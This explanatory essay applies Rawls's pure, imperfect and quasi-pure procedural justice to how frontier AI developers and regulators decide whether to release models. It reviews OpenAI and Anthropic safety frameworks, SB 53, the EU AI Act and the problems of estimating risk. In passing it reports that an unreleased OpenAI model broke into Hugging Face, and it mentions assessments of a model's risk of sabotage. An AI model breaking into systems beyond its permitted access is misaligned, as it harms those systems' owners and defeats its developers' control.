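# Pure procedural justice and the decision to release frontier AI models

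## What are Rawls's forms of procedural justice?

Pure procedural justice is the idea that some outcomes are fair only because a fair procedure produced them. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave the idea its name and its usual formulation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, later revised). He had the distribution of income and wealth in mind, but the idea also bears on a company's decision whether to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, whether to selected users, to the public, or as weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone can download. There is no agreed standard for when a release is safe enough. Can a release then be legitimate because of how the decision was made?

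Rawls's pure procedural justice is much narrower than the phrase "fair process" suggests, and for many questions of law and policy he relied on a mixed form instead.

### The cake, the trial and the bets

Rawls introduced the forms in §14 of the book to address a problem about distributive shares. Income, offices and advantages move constantly among millions of people, and nobody could judge each movement on its own merits. He proposed designing the social system so that whatever distribution results is just, at least within a certain range. He explained the proposal by comparing three simple cases.

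In Rawls's first example, several people want to divide a cake and consider equal shares fair. One of them cuts, and the others choose before him. Since the cutter gets the last slice, he does best by cutting equally. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. It requires an independent standard, which is a test of the right outcome that can be stated before and apart from the procedure (here, equal slices), and a procedure sure to meet that standard. The example assumes that the cutter can cut equal slices and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thought that perfect cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

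A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. It also has an independent standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no procedure always achieves this. Lawyers can ask which rules of evidence lead to the truth most of the time, consistently with the other aims of the law, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The verdict may bind everybody, but it does not make the defendant guilty. Rawls attributes such a miscarriage of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances, with no one at fault.

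Rawls's third form is pure procedural justice, which he illustrates with gambling. If people bet on fair terms, he counts whatever distribution of money they end up with as fair, or "at least not unfair". In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the right outcome, and the outcome is fair because the players actually carried out a fair procedure.

| Form | Independent standard? | Procedure sure to meet it? | Rawls's example | What would show that an outcome is wrong |
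|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Dividing a cake | Measuring the slices |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial | Learning who committed the offence |
| Pure | No | Nothing to meet | A series of fair bets | Only a fault in the play or in its background |

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, groups the perfect and imperfect forms together as "impure". In both, the procedure is just because of the outcomes it yields, whereas in the pure form the outcomes are just because of the procedure. The entry illustrates the pure form with a lottery in which each ticket has an equal chance. This example is simpler than Rawls's gambling case, but it omits the fact that gamblers risk their own money, which is largely what Rawls's conditions on that case are about.

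Whether a matter falls under pure procedural justice depends on what one believes about right outcomes, so people can classify the same institution differently. Rawls's own example is the utilitarian, who holds that the best distribution is the one with the greatest net balance of satisfaction. This gives the utilitarian an independent standard for every distribution, at least in principle, even though nobody can calculate the total. The utilitarian must therefore regard taxes, markets and inheritance law as more or less imperfect means of meeting that standard, while Rawls regarded the same institutions, when suitably arranged, as a case of pure procedural justice.

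### What the pure form requires

Rawls states some of the requirements as part of the definition and mentions others in passing as assumptions about the gamblers. Together they are:

- There is no independent standard for the right result.
- Each bet has an expected gain of zero.
- The players enter the bets voluntarily.
- No one cheats.
- The background conditions, the circumstances that make the procedure fair, are themselves fair.
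- The players actually carry the procedure out.

Rawls ends his assumptions about the gamblers with "and so on", so the list is open. Zero expected gain is specific to betting, and a different procedure would need some counterpart to it. Fair background conditions are a general requirement, which becomes demanding when Rawls turns to the distribution of income. On his account, a fair procedure for distributing income exists only against the background of a just constitution and just economic and social institutions, run impartially, with fair equality of opportunity. Where those are missing, he does not allow distribution to "take care of itself", even within limits. So the pure form does without a standard for outcomes, but it requires a good deal of justice to be in place before the procedure starts.

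The last requirement is the one that people most easily overlook, and a small example shows what it excludes. Ana, Ben and Carla sit down with 100 coins each, so the pot stays at 300 all evening. In every round each of them stakes 10 coins and a die picks the winner, with two faces for each player. The winner gains 20 coins from the others, and each loser gives up 10. A player's expected gain is the sum of the possible gains, each multiplied by its probability:

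(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × −10) = 0

They play twelve rounds. Ana wins eight, Ben three and Carla one, and they finish with 220, 70 and 10 coins. If all of Rawls's conditions hold, this distribution is fair. Carla may regret playing, but she cannot name a share she ought to have had instead, because there is no standard apart from the game for what each player should get.

If nobody had played, and Ana had instead taken 30 coins from Ben and 90 from Carla while they were out of the room, the piles would still hold 220, 70 and 10. Ana could correctly argue that twelve honest rounds might have led to exactly this distribution, but that would not justify it.

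Or suppose they did play, but with a die that Ana had loaded to pick her half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Her expected gain per round is then (1/2 × 20) + (1/2 × −10) = 5 coins, while Ben and Carla each expect to lose 2.5. Over twelve rounds, Ana can expect to take 60 coins from them. The resulting distribution is unfair even if a fair die could have produced the same run of wins. The game is faulty in a different way if the die is fair but Carla plays only because Ana, her employer, has threatened to fire her otherwise. Nobody cheats and the expected gain is zero, but Carla has not entered the game voluntarily.

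If the coins are in thirty stacks of ten, there are 496 ways to divide the stacks among three people, including the one in which Ana has everything. Any of these divisions could result from fair bets, since two players can always toss a coin for a single stack. If a division were fair whenever it could have come about fairly, all 496 would be fair, however they had actually come about. Rawls concluded that, for goods in general, this argument would permit almost any distribution, and so "far too much".

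Under pure procedural justice, therefore, the evidence that an outcome is fair has to be evidence about how it came about. A guest who arrives after a cake has been cut can measure the slices to check whether the division was fair, without knowing who cut it. If she arrives after a round of betting, she has to find out what stakes the players agreed on, who supplied the die, and whether everyone was free to leave, because she can't judge fairness from how much each player has.

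Rawls saw a practical advantage in pure procedural justice. Once the rules and the background are just, nobody has to keep track of particular people's changing positions or require that every transaction be just in isolation. People can complain about the arrangement as a whole, but an outcome alone gives them no grounds for complaint. That is tolerable only where there is no independent standard for judging outcomes. If the three players had agreed beforehand that nobody should leave with less than 50 coins, Carla's 10 would be wrong even if the die were fair.

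### Quasi-pure procedural justice

The agreement about 50 coins would bring the game close to the form of procedural justice that Rawls relied on for legislation. He reached that form in §31, while explaining how principles of justice apply to institutions in four imagined stages. People first choose principles of justice in what he called the original position, a hypothetical choice in which nobody knows their own place in society. They then frame a constitution as delegates, make laws as legislators, and finally apply and follow the rules as judges, administrators and citizens. The constraints from each stage carry over to the next.

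In Rawls's scheme, the principles of justice are an independent standard for judging laws. Any workable constitution may still produce an unjust law, so politics starts as a case of imperfect procedural justice. Rawls added that designing a constitution would not be a well-posed problem without this standard, because the delegates are looking for the constitution most likely to lead to just laws.

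The standard often excludes some laws without determining which of the rest to enact. For these cases Rawls used what he called quasi-pure procedural justice, under which a law is just if it lies within the permitted range and the legislature, in ways that a just constitution authorises, "has in fact enacted" it. The words "in fact" repeat the requirement, from the example of the gamblers, that someone actually carry out the procedure.

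His later example, in §54, is the rate at which one generation saves for the next. The principle of just savings excludes certain extremes and says little about the middle. Suppose, with invented figures, that it excludes any rate below 10 per cent or above 25 per cent. If the legislature votes for 18 per cent, that rate is just, and so would 14 per cent have been if the legislature had voted for it. If it votes for 2 per cent, the law is unjust however correct the vote. If a minister imposes 18 per cent by decree, without authority, the figure is acceptable and the law still fails, because no authorised body chose it. The independent standard and the authorised procedure do separate work here, and neither can make up for a failure in the other. (How far later writers have developed such combinations, and whether one could govern a release, is a matter for a later section.)

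Rawls's two accounts of the form do not quite agree. In §31 he says that institutions within the permitted range are equally just, which suggests that there is no further fact about which of them is right. In §54 he is more guarded, calling the majority's decision "practically authoritative, though not definitive". He denies that such cases are instances of pure procedural justice, because the vote does not literally define the right result. He says only that those who lose the vote cannot establish their point convincingly within the public's shared conception of justice. They might therefore still be right, whereas on the first account there is nothing for them to be right about. On both accounts they should accept the vote, but only the second gives them a reason to keep looking for better arguments.

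Rawls held that the indeterminacy in his theory of justice is "not in itself a defect" and is what one should expect, though a critic could say that a theory which leaves so much open is inadequate. One reason he gave is that judgments on economic and social policy depend on speculative theories and on more information than anyone is likely to have, so often the best one can say of a law is that it is not clearly unjust. Violations of equal liberty, by contrast, tend to be plain to see in the public structure of institutions. Another reason is that the principles themselves may leave several options open even to a person who knows all the facts. Rawls did not suppose that most moral problems have a reasonable solution.

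Rawls asked that a theory's permitted range match considered judgments better than the ranges of rival theories do, and that the theory identify the graver wrongs more sharply. This is a fair reply, but it commits him to setting clear limits, because leaving choices within the range to a vote is harmless only if the limits are clear enough to exclude the serious wrongs. If they are so vague that nearly every proposal falls inside them, the mixed form becomes the pure form, and the people who run the procedure no longer answer to any standard except its rules.

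### Justice and legitimacy

The forms so far concern whether an outcome is just. People also have to live under decisions they think unjust, and Rawls came to treat the legitimacy of such decisions as a separate question. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision that those subject to it have reason to accept, even if they think it mistaken. Popularity or habit alone does not confer it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word to mean people's belief in an authority, but Langvatn (2016) explains in *Legitimate, but unjust. Just, but illegitimate* that Rawls found this definition insufficient because it gives no benchmark for when that belief is appropriate.

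Rawls discussed the meaning of "legitimacy" most directly in his 1995 reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, where he called it "a weaker idea than justice" that sets weaker limits on what people may do. It allows some leeway, but both the procedure and the outcome must still be sufficiently just. Langvatn warns against concluding that "legitimate" means no more than "roughly just". Rawls also tied legitimacy to pedigree, meaning whether the decision-makers came to office under established rules and made the law in the recognised way.

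A moderately unjust law is therefore legitimate if an authorised legislature enacted it by a sufficiently just procedure. A law with perfectly just effects is illegitimate if the body that issued it had no authority to do so, as with the minister's decree. Even a properly enacted law loses its legitimacy if its results are grossly unjust.

The second of these combinations is somewhat disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Rawls held that institutions may be legitimate but unjust, while just institutions are necessarily legitimate. This probably conflicts with Langvatn's view less than it seems to, because the entry is about whole institutions, and an institution that is just in Rawls's full sense already includes just procedures. Langvatn's example is a single law, whose content may be good even if its origin is not. Her version is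 more useful for a single decision, such as a release.

In a late essay on public reason, included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) described how a law can bind the people who voted against it. Officials and citizens must argue about fundamental questions using reasons they sincerely think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, a requirement he called the criterion of reciprocity. When they do, the law the majority supports is legitimate and binds even those who think another law more reasonable. The criterion also restricts outcomes, since Rawls held that denying basic liberties normally violates it. He could not see what reasons could both satisfy it and justify slavery or denying women the vote.

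None of this obliges the losing side to change its mind. Rawls had already written in *A Theory of Justice* that citizens submit their conduct, but not their judgment, to democratic authority. An outvoted citizen may have an independent standard for calling the result a mistake, and may be right, whereas Carla, the gambler, has no such standard if the bets were fair. Rawls also limited what outvoted citizens can be expected to accept. Over time, the burden of unjust laws should fall more or less evenly on different groups and should not be too heavy in any one case. He doubted that minorities who have suffered injustice for many years have a duty to comply.

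Pure procedural justice can be confused with pure proceduralism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that democratic legitimacy depends only on the procedural features of decision-making. A pure proceduralist can still believe that independent standards of justice exist and that bad laws violate them, whereas pure procedural justice applies only where no independent standard exists. Rawls accepted pure procedural justice for some questions but not pure proceduralism about legitimacy, because he thought a sufficiently bad outcome makes a law illegitimate whatever procedure produced it.

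Solís, in *Justicia procedimental y legitimidad en el pensamiento político de John Rawls*, argues that the relation between procedural justice and legitimacy is direct but not necessarily strong, and criticises Rawls for neglecting the values that a fair procedure has apart from its results. The criticism applies to Rawls's defence of majority rule, which he justified mainly as the best available way of securing just and effective laws. It is less convincing about his account of the constitution, where equal political liberty is a condition of a just procedure.

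Rawls developed these ideas for constitutional democracies, whose citizens cannot simply leave and whose laws are enforced. Langvatn observes that where cooperation is voluntary and nobody enforces the rules, there is little need to distinguish legitimate decisions from illegitimate ones. A company that releases a model passes no laws, but its decision may expose people to risks that they did not choose and cannot easily escape, and they may disagree deeply about whether the benefits are worth it. In those respects, they are more like Rawls's citizens than his gamblers.

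## Who decides today whether a frontier model is released, and by what standard?

The company that builds a frontier model decides whether to release it, mostly by a standard it has written itself. Leading developers publish these standards and usually call them safety frameworks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how it manages the gravest risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document on 28 May, it called the first the foundation of its approach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one main document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with first proposing policies of this kind.

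The frameworks also cover training and use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment (release).

### From the tests to the decision

Before a company can test a model for dangers, it has to choose which dangers to look for. OpenAI closely tracks capabilities that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must either occur immediately or be impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI listed three capabilities that met all five: help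 with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the scenarios of harm for each capability.

These conditions exclude many harms. A model that gradually made public debate less honest might do great harm without meeting the fifth condition. OpenAI's later Governance Framework does include harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's Code of Practice specifies the same four risks, so OpenAI seems to have widened its list because of the law. OpenAI still describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

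For each capability, the company then writes a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

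Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, known and novel. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth, on the automation of research, is the most exact. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which gives 9 times the effective scale. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress would mean roughly an 81-fold increase in a single year. Someone at Anthropic still has to judge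 how much of the acceleration is due to automation.

Testing a model against a threshold also takes judgment, because the tests are proxies. It would be unethical to test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen by having them make one, so a company might instead test whether the model can correct faulty laboratory procedures. Suppose the company decides in advance that a model scoring below 60 per cent can't give a novice meaningful help (the figures here are invented). If a model scores 40 per cent, the company can conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold, but a score of 75 per cent leaves the question open, because a model may do well on written questions and still be of little use at a laboratory bench. OpenAI describes its own tests in much this way. It considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, before reaching what it calls a "holistic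 judgment". It also treats a single set of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

Both companies have acknowledged how uncertain the results can be. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

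OpenAI may still release a model that crosses a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, software that blocks such requests, limits on who gets access, and protection of the weights against theft. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Governance Framework requires the remaining risk to fall within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI gives no figure for any of these terms. The two documents describe in detail what a dangerous model would be able to do, but they give almost no indication of how probable a disaster OpenAI would tolerate.

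Anthropic used to promise more in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version tied each level of capability to the safeguards required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what the whole industry should do. The industry list mostly calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not.

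Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic has partly answered the obvious worry about it with a new commitment. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as long as it needs to make the strong argument. But the collective action argument can justify almost any release so long as somebody else is about to do something worse. It also makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on what rivals do, and the people exposed to the risk have no more control over that than Anthropic does.

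In the last stage of OpenAI's process, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI confirmed when it updated the Preparedness Framework. Leadership may reject a recommendation, so it could in principle release a model against the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

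At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its public mission, of their decision. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the company's models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

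Outsiders can advise both companies but have no vote under either framework. OpenAI says it "may" consult external experts. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which METR and three other organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, so the comments can arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer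 have decided.

About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer does not judge whether a decision to release a model was right.

The people who apply the standard also have a large part in changing it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust, and the officer makes judgment calls about its meaning. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Governance Framework, and the company presents important ones to two boards or their committees. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after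 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally placed the model at that level on 1 September.

Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's April changes gave the Trust more power, and a framework from 2023 is unlikely to suit the models of 2026. But if a company can rewrite a threshold when a model reaches it, the threshold restrains the company only as far as the company wants to be restrained or outsiders would penalize it for the change.

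Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the same sequence under different names. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misaligned models. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which a governance body within the company must find adequate before release.

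### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must explain how they set thresholds, assess whether their safeguards are adequate and take these assessments into account when deciding to deploy. The state can seek civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, but the act gives it no power to approve or refuse a release in advance.

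Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act early may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. The law therefore relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check those disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. The approach is a reasonable way to learn about the risks, but it postpones deciding how much risk is too much.

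SB 53 sets a threshold for the size of a catastrophe but no maximum probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of such an incident per model per year, and another accepts 1 in 100. Both could comply with SB 53 by publishing their methods and keeping to them. If ten companies each released one model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 0.001 per cent at the first developer's level of risk and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, at the second's.

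The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to mitigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for failing to do so. None of the American texts gives an outside body a comparable power. But the Commission would normally use this power after a release, because providers do not need a licence beforehand.

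The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories write their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. They must define risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin. They also commit not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by those criteria.

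OpenAI's Governance Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. At the first, a model offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, with perhaps some technical help in using known methods. At the second, it removes obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking on a large scale. At the third, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. These descriptions are concrete enough for two experts to argue about whether a given model fits. But the tiers measure capability, and whether a release is acceptable also depends on the safeguards and on how much remaining risk is too much. OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not say what those levels are.

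The Code therefore has stricter requirements than SB 53 for how companies justify their decisions, but it doesn't define acceptable risk any more precisely. The Commission could find a company's justification inadequate, and in doing so might begin to set its own level of acceptable risk. For now, a company that disagreed could reply that neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit.

The US federal government has added an unenforceable agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Donald Trump published it on 29 September 2026, when he received representatives of the major AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan: the companies are to monitor their models'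 capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, submit to independent audits, and have an independent board-level committee review reports on their controls. None of these points sets a limit on risk.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also reports that it is voluntary. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The audits are the most promising part of the agreement, but if auditors use the company's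 own framework as their standard, they can find that the company violated it but not that the company took too great a risk while complying with it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that show how these arrangements work in practice. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. A model that finds and exploits software flaws is useful both to the people who maintain the software and to those who want to attack it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems first.

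On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the company, the change was in the safeguards, which now sent some requests to a weaker model. An ordinary customer could therefore use Fable 5 for most purposes without getting its full abilities in the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic made both decisions itself. Its policy makes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for deployment decisions, so they presumably had the final say. The policy's thresholds can't have determined the decisions, because none of the four in the July version covers helping people to hack, and Anthropic mentions no such threshold in its notes on the April and May revisions. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. It also stated in the policy's April revision that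 it remained free to take precautions the policy did not require, such as a pause. The restriction of Mythos Preview looks like such a precaution.

Sensible people could disagree about whether the decision was right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Someone who gives more weight to the second finding could think the restriction excessive. Someone more impressed by the first could think that two months was too little time to repair the world's software, or that determined attackers would get round the safeguards on Fable 5. Neither could point to a level of risk, set in advance, that the April release would have exceeded and the June release did not.

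Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back and later to release its successor, and the law did little to constrain either decision. SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a framework and follow it, but gave California no say over the release date or the strength of the safeguards. Fable 5 came out almost two months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect. SB 53 would have allowed a less cautious company to release the same model in April if the company's own framework permitted it.

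### What comes from outside the company

Taken together, the frameworks and laws divide the standard for a release as follows.

| Part of the standard | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of harm to assess | The company, plus the risks named in SB 53 and the EU Code |
| How large a harm is catastrophic | California, for the purposes of SB 53; otherwise the company |
| Which capabilities call for stronger safeguards | The company |
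| Which tests to run and which scores matter | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable | The company |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough | The company; in the EU, the Commission can dispute it |
| Whether the company must publish and follow a framework | California and, for the largest models, the EU |
| Whether the release goes ahead | The company |
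| Whether the model stays available | The company; in the EU, the Commission can intervene |

The law requires OpenAI to consider smaller disasters than its own definition of severe harm covers. That definition starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators, the corresponding figures are 50 deaths and one billion dollars. OpenAI has to assess the risk of these smaller disasters, but it still chooses how much of that risk to accept.

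Even the outside rules are less independent of the companies than they appear in the table. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under these frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, promises safeguards and judges whether they suffice. Legislators made parts of this method compulsory and added reporting and penalties. Building on the frameworks has advantages, since the companies know their models best and had already tried the method. It also helps explain why the laws require a framework but do not specify an acceptable chance of disaster, which the frameworks had not specified either.

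OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more outside direction. In a statement of its policy aims, OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. It also wants structured safety arguments before major training runs, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Anthropic goes further and writes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It expects that without third parties, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

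## In what sense is there no independent standard of safe release?

Neither the leading companies' frameworks nor the laws of California and the European Union set a maximum probability of catastrophe for a release. That alone does not settle which of Rawls's forms of procedural justice a release decision belongs to, because a legislature might be able to set a limit tomorrow, or nobody might ever be able to justify one. The claim that there is no independent standard of safe release can mean at least four things.

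They may mean that there is no fact about which level of risk is right, just as there was no fact about how many coins Carla ought to have had at the end of the evening. Only this claim would make a release a case of pure procedural justice.

They may instead mean that a right answer exists but nobody can yet measure it. Release decisions would then be cases of imperfect procedural justice, like criminal trials. A company could follow every step of its procedure and still release a model it should have kept back.

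Or they may mean that reasonable people disagree about the answer. Disagreement does not show which of Rawls's forms of procedural justice applies, because people disagree about questions that have answers as well as questions that don't. But it does raise the question of who may legitimately impose an answer on the others, and why the others should accept it.

Finally, they may mean that some releases would be clearly wrong, but that several answers within a permitted range are equally defensible. Rawls applied the idea of quasi-pure procedural justice to laws that fall within such a range.

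These claims are easy to confuse. Even if experts cannot agree on how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, it doesn't follow that the answer is whatever a properly run process decides. Similarly, when a jury cannot agree, there is still a fact about whether the defendant was in the house on the night of the crime.

The answer also depends on which part of the release decision we consider. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two steps that are standard in other industries. A company estimates a risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of a harm, and then compares the estimate with a limit it has set beforehand, called a risk threshold. For example, a company might set a maximum number of percentage points by which releasing a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Estimating the risk mostly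 means predicting what will happen, while setting the limit means judging what risks people may impose on one another, and for the sake of which benefits.

### How large is the risk?

An estimate of risk can be right or wrong about whether a novice using the model could make a pathogen, whether the safeguards would stop them, and how many people would try. The probability of a single unprecedented disaster is an odd sort of fact, since nobody can observe it and two careful forecasters with the same evidence may give different figures. But a forecaster who gives every release a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, when one release in fifty ends in disaster, has made a mistake, and no procedure could have made the forecast correct. So pure procedural justice does not fit this part of the decision, where the difficulty is measuring the risk.

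Koessler and colleagues gave several reasons why estimates of AI risk were unreliable in 2024. There was little data from past incidents, so estimates depended on models and expert judgment. These methods do badly with rare and severe events, and some dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. The relevant information was also divided between companies, which knew what their models could do and how people used them, and governments, which had intelligence about how many people wanted to cause harm and how capable they were. More incidents have been recorded since then, including the Hugging Face breach, but a few break-ins are poor evidence of how often disasters that kill thousands would happen.

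One suggested precaution is to divide a scenario into steps and ask separate assessors about each. A biological attack, for instance, has five steps: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assessors give an attempt a 1 in 10 chance of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. The chance of success is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the true figure for each step is 0.2, the chance is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,100. If it is 0.05, the chance is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. The higher of these two results is about 1,000 times the lower, although each comes from an unsurprising error of a factor of two at each step. In practice some of the errors would cancel out, unless the assessors all erred in the same direction. A company that has to stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low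 estimates.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, faced a milder version of this problem when it also regulated nuclear power. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains that engineers had good data on slips and lapses by operators but very little on cases where operators misunderstood the state of the plant, as they did at Three Mile Island. HSE could not predict how often this would happen, but it concluded that good design could keep such factors from increasing the chance of a large release of radioactivity tenfold or more. Even with a tenfold margin, a regulator can tell a good plant from a bad one, though this is much harder with a thousandfold margin.

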